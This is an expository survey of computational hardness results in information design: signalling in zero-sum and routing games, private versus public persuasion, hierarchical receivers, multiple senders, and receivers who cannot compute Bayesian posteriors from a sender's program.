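Dughmi (2018), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, considers a zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on an unknown state. The sender sees the state and makes one public announcement. Both players update their beliefs and play the equilibrium of the resulting average game. The sender wants to maximise the expected payoff of one of them, the row player. If $A^\omega$ is the table of the row player's payoffs in state $\omega$, a signal that leads to the posterior $\mu$ gives the row player

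$$\mathrm{val}(\mu)=\max_{x}\,\min_{j}\ \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\bigl(x^{\mathsf T}A^{\omega}\bigr)_j,$$

where $x$ is a mixed strategy, a list of probabilities for the rows, and $j$ is a column.

The linear program for a single receiver does not extend to several players, because a recommendation would have to be a mixed strategy and there are infinitely many mixed strategies. With $M$ states, $M+1$ signals are always enough, but the sender still has to work out which posteriors those signals should produce.

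To show that this is hard, Dughmi builds a game on a graph. The state is the vulnerable node, which is chosen at random. The row player is an attacker, who chooses a node and earns 1 if it is linked to the vulnerable node. A defender guards up to $d$ nodes. The attacker loses $\rho \ge 1$ if the defender guards the vulnerable node, and another $\rho$ if the defender guards the attacked node. The players learn about which node is vulnerable only from the signal.

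Full disclosure is bad for the attacker, because the defender guards the vulnerable node. If the sender reveals nothing and the graph is random, the attacker's payoff is about one half, because about half of all pairs of nodes are linked. The sender can do better by announcing a group of nodes that contains the vulnerable one. The group should be large, so the defender can guard only a small part of it. It should also have as many links as possible, so an attacker who picks a random member probably hits a neighbour of the vulnerable node.

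Suppose a random graph of $n$ nodes contains $3n/k$ hidden cliques of $k$ nodes each, covering about 95 percent of the graph. Announcing which clique contains the vulnerable node gives the attacker at least 0.8. Large groups that overlap little with the cliques contain only about half of their possible links, so announcing one of them is not much better for the attacker than revealing nothing. Dughmi proves that any scheme worth more than $0.5+\varepsilon$ to the attacker, for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, lets a fast algorithm recover a fixed fraction of the hidden cliques. A fast algorithm for finding the best scheme could therefore be used to find hidden cliques quickly.

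The planted clique conjecture is about a single hidden clique. Thousands of hidden cliques are easier to detect. In a graph with a million nodes, one hidden clique of 300 adds about 22,000 links, too few to notice against the normal random variation of about 350,000. Ten thousand such cliques add more than 200 million links, so counting links is enough to detect them. But the count doesn't show where the cliques are, and Dughmi has a short proof that finding them is no easier than finding one. Given a graph with one hidden clique, one can plant the other 9,999. The original is indistinguishable from the added cliques, so an algorithm that recovers a fixed fraction of them all has a fixed chance of recovering the original.

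### From a shrinking gap to a constant one

This rules out a fast algorithm for the exact optimum, but is weaker evidence against fast approximation. A fast algorithm can find small cliques in a random graph, with about 20 nodes when the graph has a million. The defender's penalty $\rho$ must be large enough to make groups of that size useless to the sender, so it must grow with the graph. The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 then shrinks towards zero as a share of the range of payoffs. Dughmi gets a constant gap by fixing the penalty and letting the defender guard many nodes at once. The defender then has too many strategies to list, although the game's equilibrium is still easy to compute.

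*Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) obtains a constant gap for games given as ordinary tables. It replaces the defender with a column player who has two kinds of column. One special column gives the row player 1 for hitting a neighbour of the vulnerable node and 0 otherwise. Each of the other columns depends on either the row player's node or the vulnerable node, and gives the row player −18 for a random 3.75 percent of nodes and 2 for the rest. These other columns give the row player 1.25 on average, so the column player prefers the special column when the row player's strategy and the posterior are both spread over many nodes. But there are so many of the other columns that, for any small set of nodes, at least one gives −18 on all of them. The sender and the row player therefore have to spread out, and no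 payoff needs to grow with the graph.

In this game some scheme is worth at least 0.99, and any scheme worth 0.97 reveals a fixed fraction of the cliques. If the planted clique conjecture holds, then no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee an additive error of 0.001 when payoffs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The game is too large to build in practice, because the number of columns is polynomial in the number of nodes $n$ with an exponent of more than 300,000.

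Assuming only that P ≠ NP, Bhaskar and colleagues also rule out algorithms that achieve every additive error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. They show that such an algorithm could find the single posterior with the highest value. In a version of Dughmi's game, this amounts to finding two groups of $r$ nodes with every node in one linked to every node in the other, which is known to be NP-hard. A similar proof for a fixed error is unlikely, because Cheng and co-authors had already found an algorithm for that case, which takes roughly $N^{\log N}$ steps on a game of size $N$. If the fixed-error problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a comparably fast algorithm.

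### Traffic announcements

Bhaskar and colleagues study the same question for road traffic. Many drivers choose routes selfishly, and the delay on each road depends on the number of cars and on an unknown state. A traffic service tries to minimise the average journey time by making one announcement to all drivers.

Withholding information can help here because drivers sometimes do better when a road is closed, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has one road that always takes an hour and another that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, and every trip takes an hour and a half. If the city opens an instant shortcut between the two roads that slow down with traffic, every driver uses both, and every trip takes two hours. An announcement that makes the shortcut look likely to be blocked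 has the same effect as closing it.

Finding the best announcement policy therefore requires working out which roads to close. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to get within any factor smaller than 4/3 of the best set of closures, even if delays grow linearly with traffic. Bhaskar and colleagues extend this result to signalling by using states where particular roads have enormous delays.

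They also show that when delays are linear, announcing the true state always keeps travel time within a factor of 4/3 of the best scheme's. Full disclosure would be the best policy if drivers cooperated, and with linear delays selfish driving takes at most 4/3 as long as cooperative driving. So a traffic service with limited computing power cannot guarantee a better worst-case ratio than it gets by telling drivers the truth.

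### Birthday repetition

Rubinstein (2019), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, proves that achieving a constant additive error is hard, assuming the exponential time hypothesis instead of the planted clique conjecture.

The argument starts from a 3-SAT formula of length $n$, which a standard theorem converts into a list of constraints, each on two variables, such that either some assignment satisfies all of them or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction. The number of variables is $n$ up to logarithmic factors, and each variable appears in only a few constraints. A verifier then questions two provers separately about their supposed solution. If the verifier asks each prover for the value of one random variable, the two variables share a constraint with probability of order $1/n$, so the verifier almost never learns anything from the answers.

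In birthday repetition, which Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz introduced in a 2014 paper on proofs with several provers, the verifier instead asks each prover about a group of $\sqrt n$ variables. This gives $n$ pairs with one variable from each group, so with constant probability some constraint connects the two groups. The name comes from the birthday paradox. With two groups of 16 strangers, there is about an even chance that someone in one group shares a birthday with someone in the other, because there are 256 such pairs.

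Rubinstein turns the provers into the players of a zero-sum game, Alice and Bob, and the sender wants Alice to do well. The difficulty is that the game becomes easy once the signal is public, so the hard work has to lie in choosing the signal. The state therefore includes a random assignment to a random group of variables. Alice and Bob each choose a group and an assignment to it. Leaving out some terms that keep the players' choices of group close to uniform and make them use the signal, Alice's payoff is

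$$\delta\,c(\text{Alice},\text{nature})-\delta^2\,c(\text{Bob},\text{nature})+\delta^3\,c(\text{Alice},\text{Bob}),$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant and $c$ is 1 if two assignments satisfy every constraint between their groups, and 0 otherwise.

Nature's assignment is random and usually not part of any solution. If the constraints have a solution, the sender can announce a shift that turns nature's assignment into part of it, together with a full solution in shifted form. All three checks then succeed, and Alice gets $\delta-\delta^2+\delta^3$. If there is no solution, Bob can imitate how Alice chooses assignments. The check between Alice and Bob then fails with constant probability, and Alice loses a constant fraction of the $\delta^3$, whatever the sender announces.

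A player has to choose values for $\sqrt n$ variables, so the game has size $N = 2^{\Theta(\sqrt n)}$, and $n$ is proportional to $(\log N)^2$. If 3-SAT takes time $2^{n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, then finding a nearly optimal scheme takes about

$$2^{n}\approx 2^{(\log N)^2}=N^{\log N}.$$

Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. For $N$ equal to a million, it is about $10^{120}$ steps, which is too many to run in practice but far fewer than the $10^{301{,}030}$ steps of an algorithm that takes time $2^N$. An exponential lower bound is impossible because Cheng and co-authors' algorithm already runs in quasi-polynomial time. It works because a random sample of about $\log N$ states represents any posterior well enough for a fixed error, and there are only about $N^{\log N}$ such samples.

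Groups of one variable would give a game of polynomial size, but the effect on Alice's payoff would be of order $1/n$, too small to rule out approximation to within a fixed additive error. Rubinstein uses a game of that kind to prove that coming within a certain fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard, though Alice's payoffs in it can be negative as well as positive. Groups much larger than $\sqrt n$ would enlarge the game so much that the lower bound would be weaker.

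Rubinstein considered ETH more believable than the planted clique conjecture, because it concerns the hardest formulas and not typical graphs. ETH was the one that turned out to be false, but Rubinstein's proof still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the game under a much weaker assumption. Such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT formulas of length $n$ in time $2^{\sqrt n}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it is enough to assume that no algorithm can do this. OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than that.

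The same paper considers a sender who breaks the commitment without the players noticing. For example, a mechanic promises to report any fault found in a used car, but secretly favours the seller and always reports that the car is in excellent condition. The buyer interprets the report as if the promise were true. The mechanic's lie is simple, but Rubinstein shows that choosing the false promise and the real scheme well is NP-hard in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the problem remains NP-hard even if the sender accepts an additive error of $1-2^{-n}$. The sender may need to promise a scheme that would be credible and useful to the players if it were honest, and in Rubinstein's game a suitable scheme exists only if the underlying constraints have a solution.

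### Private messages and public announcements

Much of the difficulty remains even if the receivers do not affect one another. In a model introduced by Arieli and Babichenko, each receiver chooses whether to adopt something, such as a product, and cares only about the state and their own choice. The sender's payoff depends on who adopts and never falls when another receiver adopts. The sender may be able to message each receiver privately or may have to make one announcement to everybody.

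Dughmi and Xu (2017), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, give an example of how much this matters. In the case of nine receivers, the product is good with probability 0.1. Adopting it is worth 1 to a receiver if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the sender gets 1 if at least one receiver adopts. The best public announcement is the prosecutor's scheme, which 20 percent of the time makes everybody believe the product is good with probability one half. With private messages, the sender recommends a good product to everybody and a bad one to a single receiver chosen at random. A receiver who gets a recommendation knows the product is good with probability one half and adopts it. Somebody therefore adopts every time, so the sender's payoff is 1 instead of 0.2.

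Private messages also make the best scheme easier to compute. Let $x_i(\omega)$ be the probability of recommending adoption to receiver $i$ in state $\omega$, and let $u_i(\omega)$ be the receiver's gain from adopting. With private messages there is one obedience constraint for each receiver,

$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,x_i(\omega)\,u_i(\omega)\ \ge\ 0.$$

With a public announcement, everybody sees the whole list $S$ of people who should adopt, so there is a constraint for every possible list and every receiver on it:

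$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(S\mid\omega)\,u_i(\omega)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Dughmi and Xu prove that the private problem is exactly as hard as choosing the best set of adopters when each adopter also carries a separate bonus or penalty. This is easy if the sender cares only about the number of adopters, or if each extra adopter is worth at least as much when more people have already adopted. If extra adopters bring diminishing returns, Dughmi and Xu show how to get arbitrarily close to $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the optimum. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, had already shown that guaranteeing a better fraction is NP-hard, even with two states.

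With two states, a simple scheme achieves this fraction. The sender recommends adoption to each receiver independently, as often as that receiver's obedience constraint allows, so the sender doesn't need to know which sets of adopters are most valuable. In the example, the sender recommends a bad product to each of the nine receivers with probability 1/9, and at least one receiver adopts about 69 percent of the time across good and bad products.

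Public announcements are much harder to optimise than private messages. Suppose the sender only wants to maximise the number of adopters. With private messages, the problem splits into a separate prosecutor's problem for each receiver. Dughmi and Xu show that with a public announcement, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the optimum. Their proof again uses a graph, in which each node represents both a receiver and a state, and all states are equally likely. Receiver $i$ gains 1/2 from adopting if the state is $i$, loses 1 if the state is a neighbour of $i$, and loses a tiny amount otherwise.

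Two neighbours can never both adopt after the same announcement, because receiver $i$ adopts only if state $i$ is at least twice as likely as the neighbouring state $j$, and receiver $j$ adopts only if state $j$ is at least twice as likely as state $i$. The adopters therefore always form a set with no links between them, and a good scheme has to divide the graph into a few large sets of this kind. This is graph colouring, where neighbours must have different colours. It is NP-hard even to distinguish a graph in which a few colours can cover almost every node from one in which every set without links is tiny.

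### Receivers who accept a small loss

As in the single-receiver problem, the sender's task may become easier if the receivers follow recommendations that are worse than their best action by up to $\varepsilon$. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) summarises earlier results of this kind. For receivers with two actions, Xu found a polynomial-time algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum when the value of an additional adopter to the sender never rises as the number of adopters grows. Maximising the number of adopters meets this condition, so letting receivers lose up to $\varepsilon$ removes the hardness that Dughmi and Xu proved.

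The argument again uses sampling. Replacing a posterior with a small random sample of states changes each receiver's expected payoff only slightly. A receiver who was exactly indifferent might then refuse to adopt, but one who tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon$ will still adopt. With a sample of constant size, a few receivers still respond wrongly, but this hardly matters to a sender whose payoff depends on the number of adopters, and all samples of that size can be searched in polynomial time.

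It does matter if the sender's payoff depends on a threshold, as in an election. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example with three voters and three equally likely states, each of which is good for a different voter. Voting for the sender's candidate gives a voter 1 in their good state and −1 in the other two, while voting for the opponent always gives −1/4. With no information, each voter expects −1/3 from voting for the sender's candidate, so the candidate gets no votes. If the sender always reveals the state, the candidate gets one vote. But if the sender truthfully rules out one of the two states that did not occur, chosen at random, two voters each see an even chance that the state is good for them. They then expect 0 from voting for the candidate, which is better than −1/4, so the candidate always wins two votes to one.

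Finding such a scheme for a large electorate is hard even if voters accept a small loss. Assuming ETH, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that achieving any approximation, however weak, takes quasi-polynomial time. Since ETH is false, this result also needs a weaker assumption in its place. They also give a quasi-polynomial algorithm that works for general payoffs if the sender can efficiently work out how receivers should break ties. The number of samples it uses grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which is enough to get every receiver's response right at once.

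### When some receivers see other people's messages

Communication in many organisations is somewhere between private and public. For example, a supplier may send a report to one department, and the head of the branch may read it too. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, studies receivers arranged in a hierarchy, where each superior sees every message sent to the people below. The hierarchy is a forest if nobody has more than one immediate superior.

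Three managers are enough to show the effect. The product is good with probability 1/2, and the supplier needs at least two managers to buy. The first manager buys if the probability that the product is good is at least 1/2, and the other two buy if it is at least 2/3.

With private messages the supplier always succeeds. The first manager learns nothing and buys. The other two both get a recommendation if the product is good, and one of them, chosen at random, gets it if the product is bad. But if the first manager can read the other two's messages, a single recommendation reveals that the product is bad, so under this scheme the supplier succeeds only when the product is good, which is half the time. The best scheme for this hierarchy succeeds with probability 5/6, partly by having the supplier openly admit that a bad product is bad a third of the time. If the managers form a chain, in which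 each sees everything sent to those below, the best probability is 3/4, the same as with a public announcement.

Zabarnyi's results assume two states and two actions per receiver. In a forest, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best scheme if the sender cares only about the number of adopters, or if each adopter has a fixed value. If each extra adopter is more valuable when more others adopt, the problem is NP-hard even when the hierarchy consists of separate chains of three people, although it is easy with private messages. Zabarnyi also shows that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can get within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. A simple algorithm still guarantees a fraction $1/(h+1)$ of the optimum, where $h$ is the number of levels below the top, or one third for chains of three.

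It is essential that nobody has more than one immediate superior. Otherwise, the same kind of hardness appears even with only two levels and a sender who cares only about the number of adopters.

### Several senders

In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain and colleagues (2024) study several senders who each choose a signalling scheme to influence one receiver. They prove that computing a sender's best response to the others' schemes is NP-hard. For any one sender, the receiver resembles the receiver of unknown type from the single-sender problem, because the other senders' signals change how the receiver reacts.

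Hossain and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium among the senders is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding one. They include finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. The senders' problem is easy if at least two of them can each reveal the whole state, because full disclosure by every sender is then an equilibrium, as no sender can hide what another reveals. The hard cases must therefore be ones where fewer than two senders can reveal the whole state, for instance because they have too few signals to distinguish every state.

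## When the receiver cannot work out what a signal means

In the problems discussed so far, the sender did the hard computing, and the receiver either had unlimited computing power or could follow a recommendation without checking it. To interpret a signal, a receiver must apply Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of that signal in every state. A receiver may know exactly how the sender produces signals and still have no feasible way to calculate those probabilities.

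### Having the code without the likelihoods

Dughmi's defence of commitment was that a company can publish the source code of its disclosures. Suppose a credit-rating agency does this. Its program takes a firm's true condition $\omega$ and a string $R$ of $r$ coin flips, and it outputs a rating $s$. An investor who has the code can run it on an imaginary sound firm or an imaginary failing one as often as they like. But the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs is a count over every possible string of flips:

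$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\text{number of strings } R \text{ for which the program outputs } s \text{ in state } \omega}{2^{r}}.$$

With 100 flips, each run may take a millisecond, but the count covers $2^{100}$ strings.

Economists usually skip this step because they start with a signalling scheme's table of likelihoods. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) instead gives the receiver the program, written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any program with a bounded running time can be written this way without becoming much longer. Liu then looks for a selector, an algorithm that takes the circuit and the signal and returns an action. A selector is tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the circuit and the signal.

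The states, actions, prior and payoffs are all fixed in advance, and there may be only two states and two actions. Any difficulty in the receiver's problem must therefore come from interpreting the signal. The adviser's problem, in contrast, was hard because of the number of states, which ran to billions with 20 stocks.

A guessing game illustrates all of Liu's results. The firm is sound or failing with equal probability, and the investor guesses which. The investor gets 1 for a correct guess and 1/2 for a wrong one.

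### Exact best responses

Liu's first theorem concerns a receiver who must always take a best response. This is trivial if one action is best in every state, because the receiver can take that action and ignore the signal. Otherwise, assuming P differs from PP, no polynomial-time selector works for all circuits.

PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that amount to deciding whether a fast randomised computation outputs "yes" more than half the time. The standard example is majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments of true and false satisfy a given logical formula. Finding satisfying assignments doesn't settle this unless they make up more than half of the total.

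Liu shows that an investor who could always respond optimally could also answer this question. Take any formula and let $z$ be the unknown fraction of assignments that satisfy it. The agency's program works as follows:

1. Pick a random assignment and check whether it satisfies the formula.
2. Flip three more coins, which have eight equally likely outcomes.
3. If the assignment fails, output the signal $g$ on four of the eight outcomes for a sound firm and on six for a failing one.
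4. If the assignment succeeds, output $g$ on six outcomes for a sound firm and on four for a failing one.
5. Otherwise output the signal $b$.

An investor who saw $g$ and knew that the assignment had failed would put the probability of a sound firm at $4/(4+6)=0.4$. Knowing that it had succeeded would make this 0.6. The investor sees only $g$, which has the same overall probability, 5/8, whether the assignment fails or succeeds. The correct posterior is therefore a mixture of the two beliefs, weighted by $z$:

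$$\Pr(\text{sound}\mid g)=0.4(1-z)+0.6z=0.4+0.2z.$$

This is above one half exactly when $z$ is, so the investor should guess "sound" if most assignments satisfy the formula and "failing" if most do not. The program is easy to write because it only has to check one random assignment at a time and never computes $z$. If exactly half the assignments satisfy the formula, the investor is indifferent and the guess reveals nothing. Liu handles this case by adding a few more coin flips that push an exact tie slightly below one half and leave every true majority above it.

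The same construction works in any decision problem where no single action is always best. In such a problem, the best action changes at some belief, and two beliefs close to it, one on either side, can replace 0.4 and 0.6.

The signal $g$ is hard to interpret even though the program has only two possible outputs and the investor sees $g$ in five cases out of eight.

The example also shows that checking whether a scheme is persuasive can be hard. Suppose the agency's program prints "sound" instead of $g$ and "failing" instead of $b$. An investor does best to follow both recommendations if $z$ is at least one half, and to do the opposite of both if $z$ is smaller. So even with the source code and only two possible recommendations, checking obedience exactly can be as hard as majority satisfiability.

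The theorem's assumption, P ≠ PP, is mild. It follows from P ≠ NP, because PP contains NP, and it could hold even if P equalled NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96 percent, after lowering it from 97 to 95 when ETH was refuted and raising it by a point when VP ≠ VNP was proved. The refutation of ETH is relevant here because Anthropic's algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, and the investor needs to solve a counting problem too. But the algorithm's running time is far from polynomial, so it doesn't contradict P ≠ PP.

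The theorem's practical weakness is that the mistakes it concerns can be tiny. If the formula has 100 variables and the satisfying assignments outnumber the others by the smallest possible margin, the posterior is within $10^{-30}$ of one half. An investor who guesses wrong in that case loses almost nothing. When $z$ is far from one half, the investor can find the right answer by running the program a few hundred times. A receiver might therefore reasonably settle for a choice that is close to optimal.

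### Coming close after every signal

Liu's next result allows approximation but still requires a good action after every signal that can occur. The receiver must get at least a fraction $c$ of the best expected payoff available given that signal. Assuming P ≠ NP, a deterministic polynomial-time selector can guarantee this if and only if

$$c\ \le\ \max_{a}\,\min_{\omega}\,\frac{u(a,\omega)}{\max_{a'}u(a',\omega)}.$$

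The right-hand side is the fraction of the best payoff that a receiver can guarantee by choosing one action in advance and ignoring the signal. Each action has a worst state, where it earns the smallest fraction of what the best action there would earn, and the receiver chooses the action for which this smallest fraction is highest. In the guessing game, a wrong guess earns 1/2 and a right one earns 1, so the threshold is 1/2. An investor can guarantee this much by always guessing "sound", but guaranteeing 51 percent after every signal is intractable.

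The proof turns such a guarantee into a fast search for a solution to any logical formula. Given two formulas, A and B, the program outputs $g$ for a sound firm if a random assignment satisfies A, and for a failing firm if the assignment satisfies B. If only A has a solution, $g$ can occur only when the firm is sound. The correct guess then gives a payoff of 1 and the other gives 1/2, so a selector that guarantees 51 percent must return "sound". If the selector instead returns "failing", A cannot be the only formula with a solution. This means that if either formula has a solution, B does, so the search can safely discard A. Similarly, it can discard B if the selector returns "sound".

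We can solve a formula with 100 variables by setting the first variable to true in one copy and false in another, then using the selector to choose which copy to discard. We repeat this on the remaining copy with the second variable, and so on. After 100 rounds, a single complete assignment remains. If the original formula has any solution, this assignment is one, and it is easy to check. The search needs 100 runs of the selector, while trying every assignment would take $2^{100}$ checks.

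There are again only two signals, but the hard one may almost never occur. If A has one solution among $2^{100}$ assignments and B has none, the investor sees $g$ with probability $2^{-101}$. A rule that fails only after this signal therefore reduces the investor's average payoff by essentially nothing. Liu identifies the requirement to succeed after every signal as a source of difficulty separate from the number of signals. The proof supports this, but also suggests that the requirement is stricter than most receivers would want.

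Randomising helps a little. An investor who ignores the rating and tosses a coin has an expected payoff of 3/4 in either state, so the threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4 for selectors that can randomise. Doing better than 3/4 is still intractable, under a randomised version of the assumption that P ≠ NP. Randomising doesn't help a receiver who needs an exact best response, because every action they might choose must then be optimal.

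### Coming close on average

A more natural goal is to do well on average over the signals that the program actually produces. Liu compares the receiver's expected payoff, before the signal arrives, with that of an unbounded Bayesian who has the same program. Here the threshold is

$$\frac{\text{best expected payoff with no information}}{\text{expected payoff with full information}}.$$

In the guessing game, an investor who ignores the signal and sticks to one guess expects $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$, while one who always knew the truth would get 1, so the threshold is 3/4. The first investor always gets at least 75 percent of what the unbounded Bayesian gets, because no program is worth more than full information. But no polynomial-time selector can guarantee 76 percent for every program.

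This result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that BPP differs from SZK. BPP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. SZK contains problems in which a powerful prover can convince a fast verifier that the answer is yes without revealing anything else. A typical SZK problem is to decide whether two programs that output random strings produce nearly the same distribution or nearly disjoint ones. Liu points out that several cryptosystems would be insecure if every problem in SZK were easy.

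In the proof, the rating agency runs one of two such programs if the firm is sound and the other if it is failing, and publishes the output as its rating. If the two distributions are nearly disjoint, the rating almost always reveals the firm's condition to an unbounded investor, who can expect a payoff close to 1. A selector that guarantees 76 percent of that payoff would then earn about 0.76. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the rating reveals almost nothing, and nobody can earn much more than 0.75. Anyone with such a selector could therefore compare the two programs by simulating the game many times, each time choosing a condition at random, generating a rating and running the selector on it, and then averaging the payoffs. An average near 0.75 would mean that the distributions are nearly the same, and an average of 0.76 or more would mean that they are nearly disjoint.

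The same threshold applies to selectors that may occasionally fail. Liu considers randomised selectors that must reach the fraction $c$ only with probability $1-\delta$ over their own coin flips. The only change to the proof is to repeat the simulation with several independent sets of coin flips, so that at least one is likely to give a good rule.

These percentages depend on how one writes down the payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff in the guessing game changes no decision, but it raises the threshold for every signal from 50 to about 95 percent and the threshold for the average from 75 to about 98 percent. The figures 1/2 and 3/4 are therefore poor measures of how much a limited receiver loses. Under any such change, the thresholds are still exactly what a receiver can guarantee without looking at the signal, and no fast algorithm can guarantee anything better for all programs.

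### Sampling when there are few signals

In the proof about average performance, the signals are long strings, and there are exponentially many of them. With few possible signals, a simple method works. Liu's Monte Carlo selector does the following:

1. Run the program $N$ times in each state and record the signals.
2. When the real signal arrives, count how often it appeared in each state.
3. Use these frequencies in Bayes' rule as if they were the true likelihoods, and take the action that looks best.
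4. If the signal never appeared, take some default action.

In the guessing game, this means guessing whichever condition produced the rating more often in the simulations. Let $K$ be the number of possible signals, $|A|$ the number of actions, $U$ the largest payoff and $V$ the best expected payoff with no information. Liu proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selector gets at least a fraction $c$ of the unbounded receiver's expected payoff if

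$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2U^2\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)^2}{(1-c)^2V^2}\left(K\ln|A|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

The term $K\ln|A|$ is there because a rule for responding to $K$ signals is one of $|A|^K$ possible rules, and the sample has to be large enough to estimate the payoffs of all of them at once. For the guessing game, the bound becomes

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{16}{9(1-c)^2}\left(K\ln 2+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

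An investor facing two possible ratings needs about 4,800 runs in each state to get 95 percent of the optimum with 99 percent confidence. With 1,000 possible ratings, about half a million are enough. If the rating is a string of 100 bits, the bound on the number of runs exceeds $10^{32}$.

Liu also proves that the dependence on $K$, $\delta$ and $c$ cannot improve by more than a constant factor, at least when $c$ is high and the method learns about the program only from a fixed sample drawn in advance. The proof uses the same guessing game, with many signals that each shift the investor's belief slightly one way or the other. The investor has to learn each signal's direction separately.

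This method handles the example built on majority satisfiability. With only two signals, 4,800 runs per state are enough, even though finding the exact best response is intractable. If $z$ is so close to one half that the sample leads to the wrong guess, the receiver loses very little utility. The method can also miss an informative signal that almost never occurs, which is why it doesn't contradict the result that doing well after every signal is hard. Because any sample may be unrepresentative, the method gives no guarantee that holds with certainty. Liu conjectures that a deterministic selector can do well on average when there are few signals, but this remains open.

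The hardness theorems limit persuasion less than they might seem to. By the revelation principle, a sender facing a perfect Bayesian never needs more signals than there are actions. If the sender publishes a program that only recommends actions, and there aren't too many actions, a limited receiver can test the recommendations by simulation and do nearly as well as an unbounded one. The average-case hardness applies to schemes with a huge number of possible signals. Nature may generate such signals, or a sender may have a reason to prefer them when the receiver's computing power is limited.

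Statisticians already rely on sampling when exact Bayesian inference is infeasible. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists several families of approximate methods, including approximate Bayesian computation, which closely resembles Liu's selector. It simulates data under different hypotheses and keeps the hypotheses whose simulated data resemble the real data. Accepting near matches makes the method usable when exact matches are too rare, but the user must then decide which differences between signals don't matter.

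### Learning from what other people do

A similar difficulty arises without a sender, when people learn from one another's decisions. Suppose each member of a group has some private evidence about a yes-or-no question. In every round, each member announces the answer they currently think is more likely and hears the announcements of certain others. Everybody is honest and knows who listens to whom.

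The first round is easy to interpret because each announcement reveals one person's private evidence, so a listener can add up the evidence from everyone they hear. The next round is harder because two people may now agree only because both listened to the same third person. To work out what their agreement means, the listener has to consider which combinations of private evidence could have led to those announcements.

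*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding the right answer after just two rounds of announcements is NP-hard. The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of nodes that include at least one end of every link in a graph. For graphs with $n$ nodes, it is NP-hard to distinguish those that have a cover of at most $0.85n$ nodes from those in which every cover has at least $0.999n$.

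To turn this into a group, put one person with private evidence at each node. For each link, add a person who has no evidence of their own but hears the two people at its ends, and who says "yes" if at least one of them did. The receiver hears only the people on the links, who all say "yes", and can conclude that the people at the nodes with "yes" evidence form a vertex cover. If every cover is very large, at least 99.9 percent of the people at the nodes must have had "yes" evidence. If there is a smaller cover, then with the probabilities that Hazła and colleagues choose, the share was very probably below 99.8 percent. One more person supplies contrary evidence, which is strong enough to outweigh the "yes" evidence in the second case but not in the first. The difference between the two cases grows in proportion to $n$, so in a large group the receiver ought to be almost certain of one answer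 in the first case and of the opposite answer in the second.

The same researchers later strengthened this result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) by letting the number of rounds grow with the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, PP and problems such as deciding who wins certain two-player games. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. Each change of turn adds another layer of observers to the network and two more rounds of announcements. The receiver at the end should be nearly certain of "yes" if the first player can force a win and nearly certain of "no" otherwise.

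As far as anyone knows, PSPACE-hard problems are much harder than NP-complete ones, so a receiver who could solve every problem in NP might still be unable to interpret a long discussion. Hązła and colleagues show that fifty kinds of private signal are enough to make interpretation this hard, so the difficulty doesn't depend on extreme private evidence.

The problem remains hard when people announce exact probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It is NP-hard to tell whether one should be nearly certain of one answer or nearly certain of the other, and computing the exact belief is #P-hard. The natural method, which eliminates combinations of private evidence that contradict the announcements, takes exponential time. With 20 people who each have yes-or-no evidence, its worst-case bound is on the order of $10^{15}$ steps.

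The hard cases in these results differ from Liu's. In the majority example, exact best responses are hard to find because the correct belief can be extremely close to the point of indifference. In the groups, the correct belief is close to 0 or 1, so a wrong answer would be a serious mistake. But Hazła and colleagues say that the private evidence behind the hard announcements arises with exponentially small probability, and they leave open whether such reasoning is hard for evidence that is reasonably likely to occur. Liu's theorem about average performance avoids this limitation because its programs are hard to interpret on the signals they typically produce, although the programs themselves are still worst cases.

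### Whether the worst cases matter

Published credit ratings are not based on majority satisfiability, which is the obvious objection to these results. The theorems rule out a single fast algorithm that can interpret every program, but Liu accepts that they don't show any particular program is hard to interpret. Real signals may have structure that a receiver can use, such as likelihoods with a simple formula, or a few summary numbers that contain all the relevant information.

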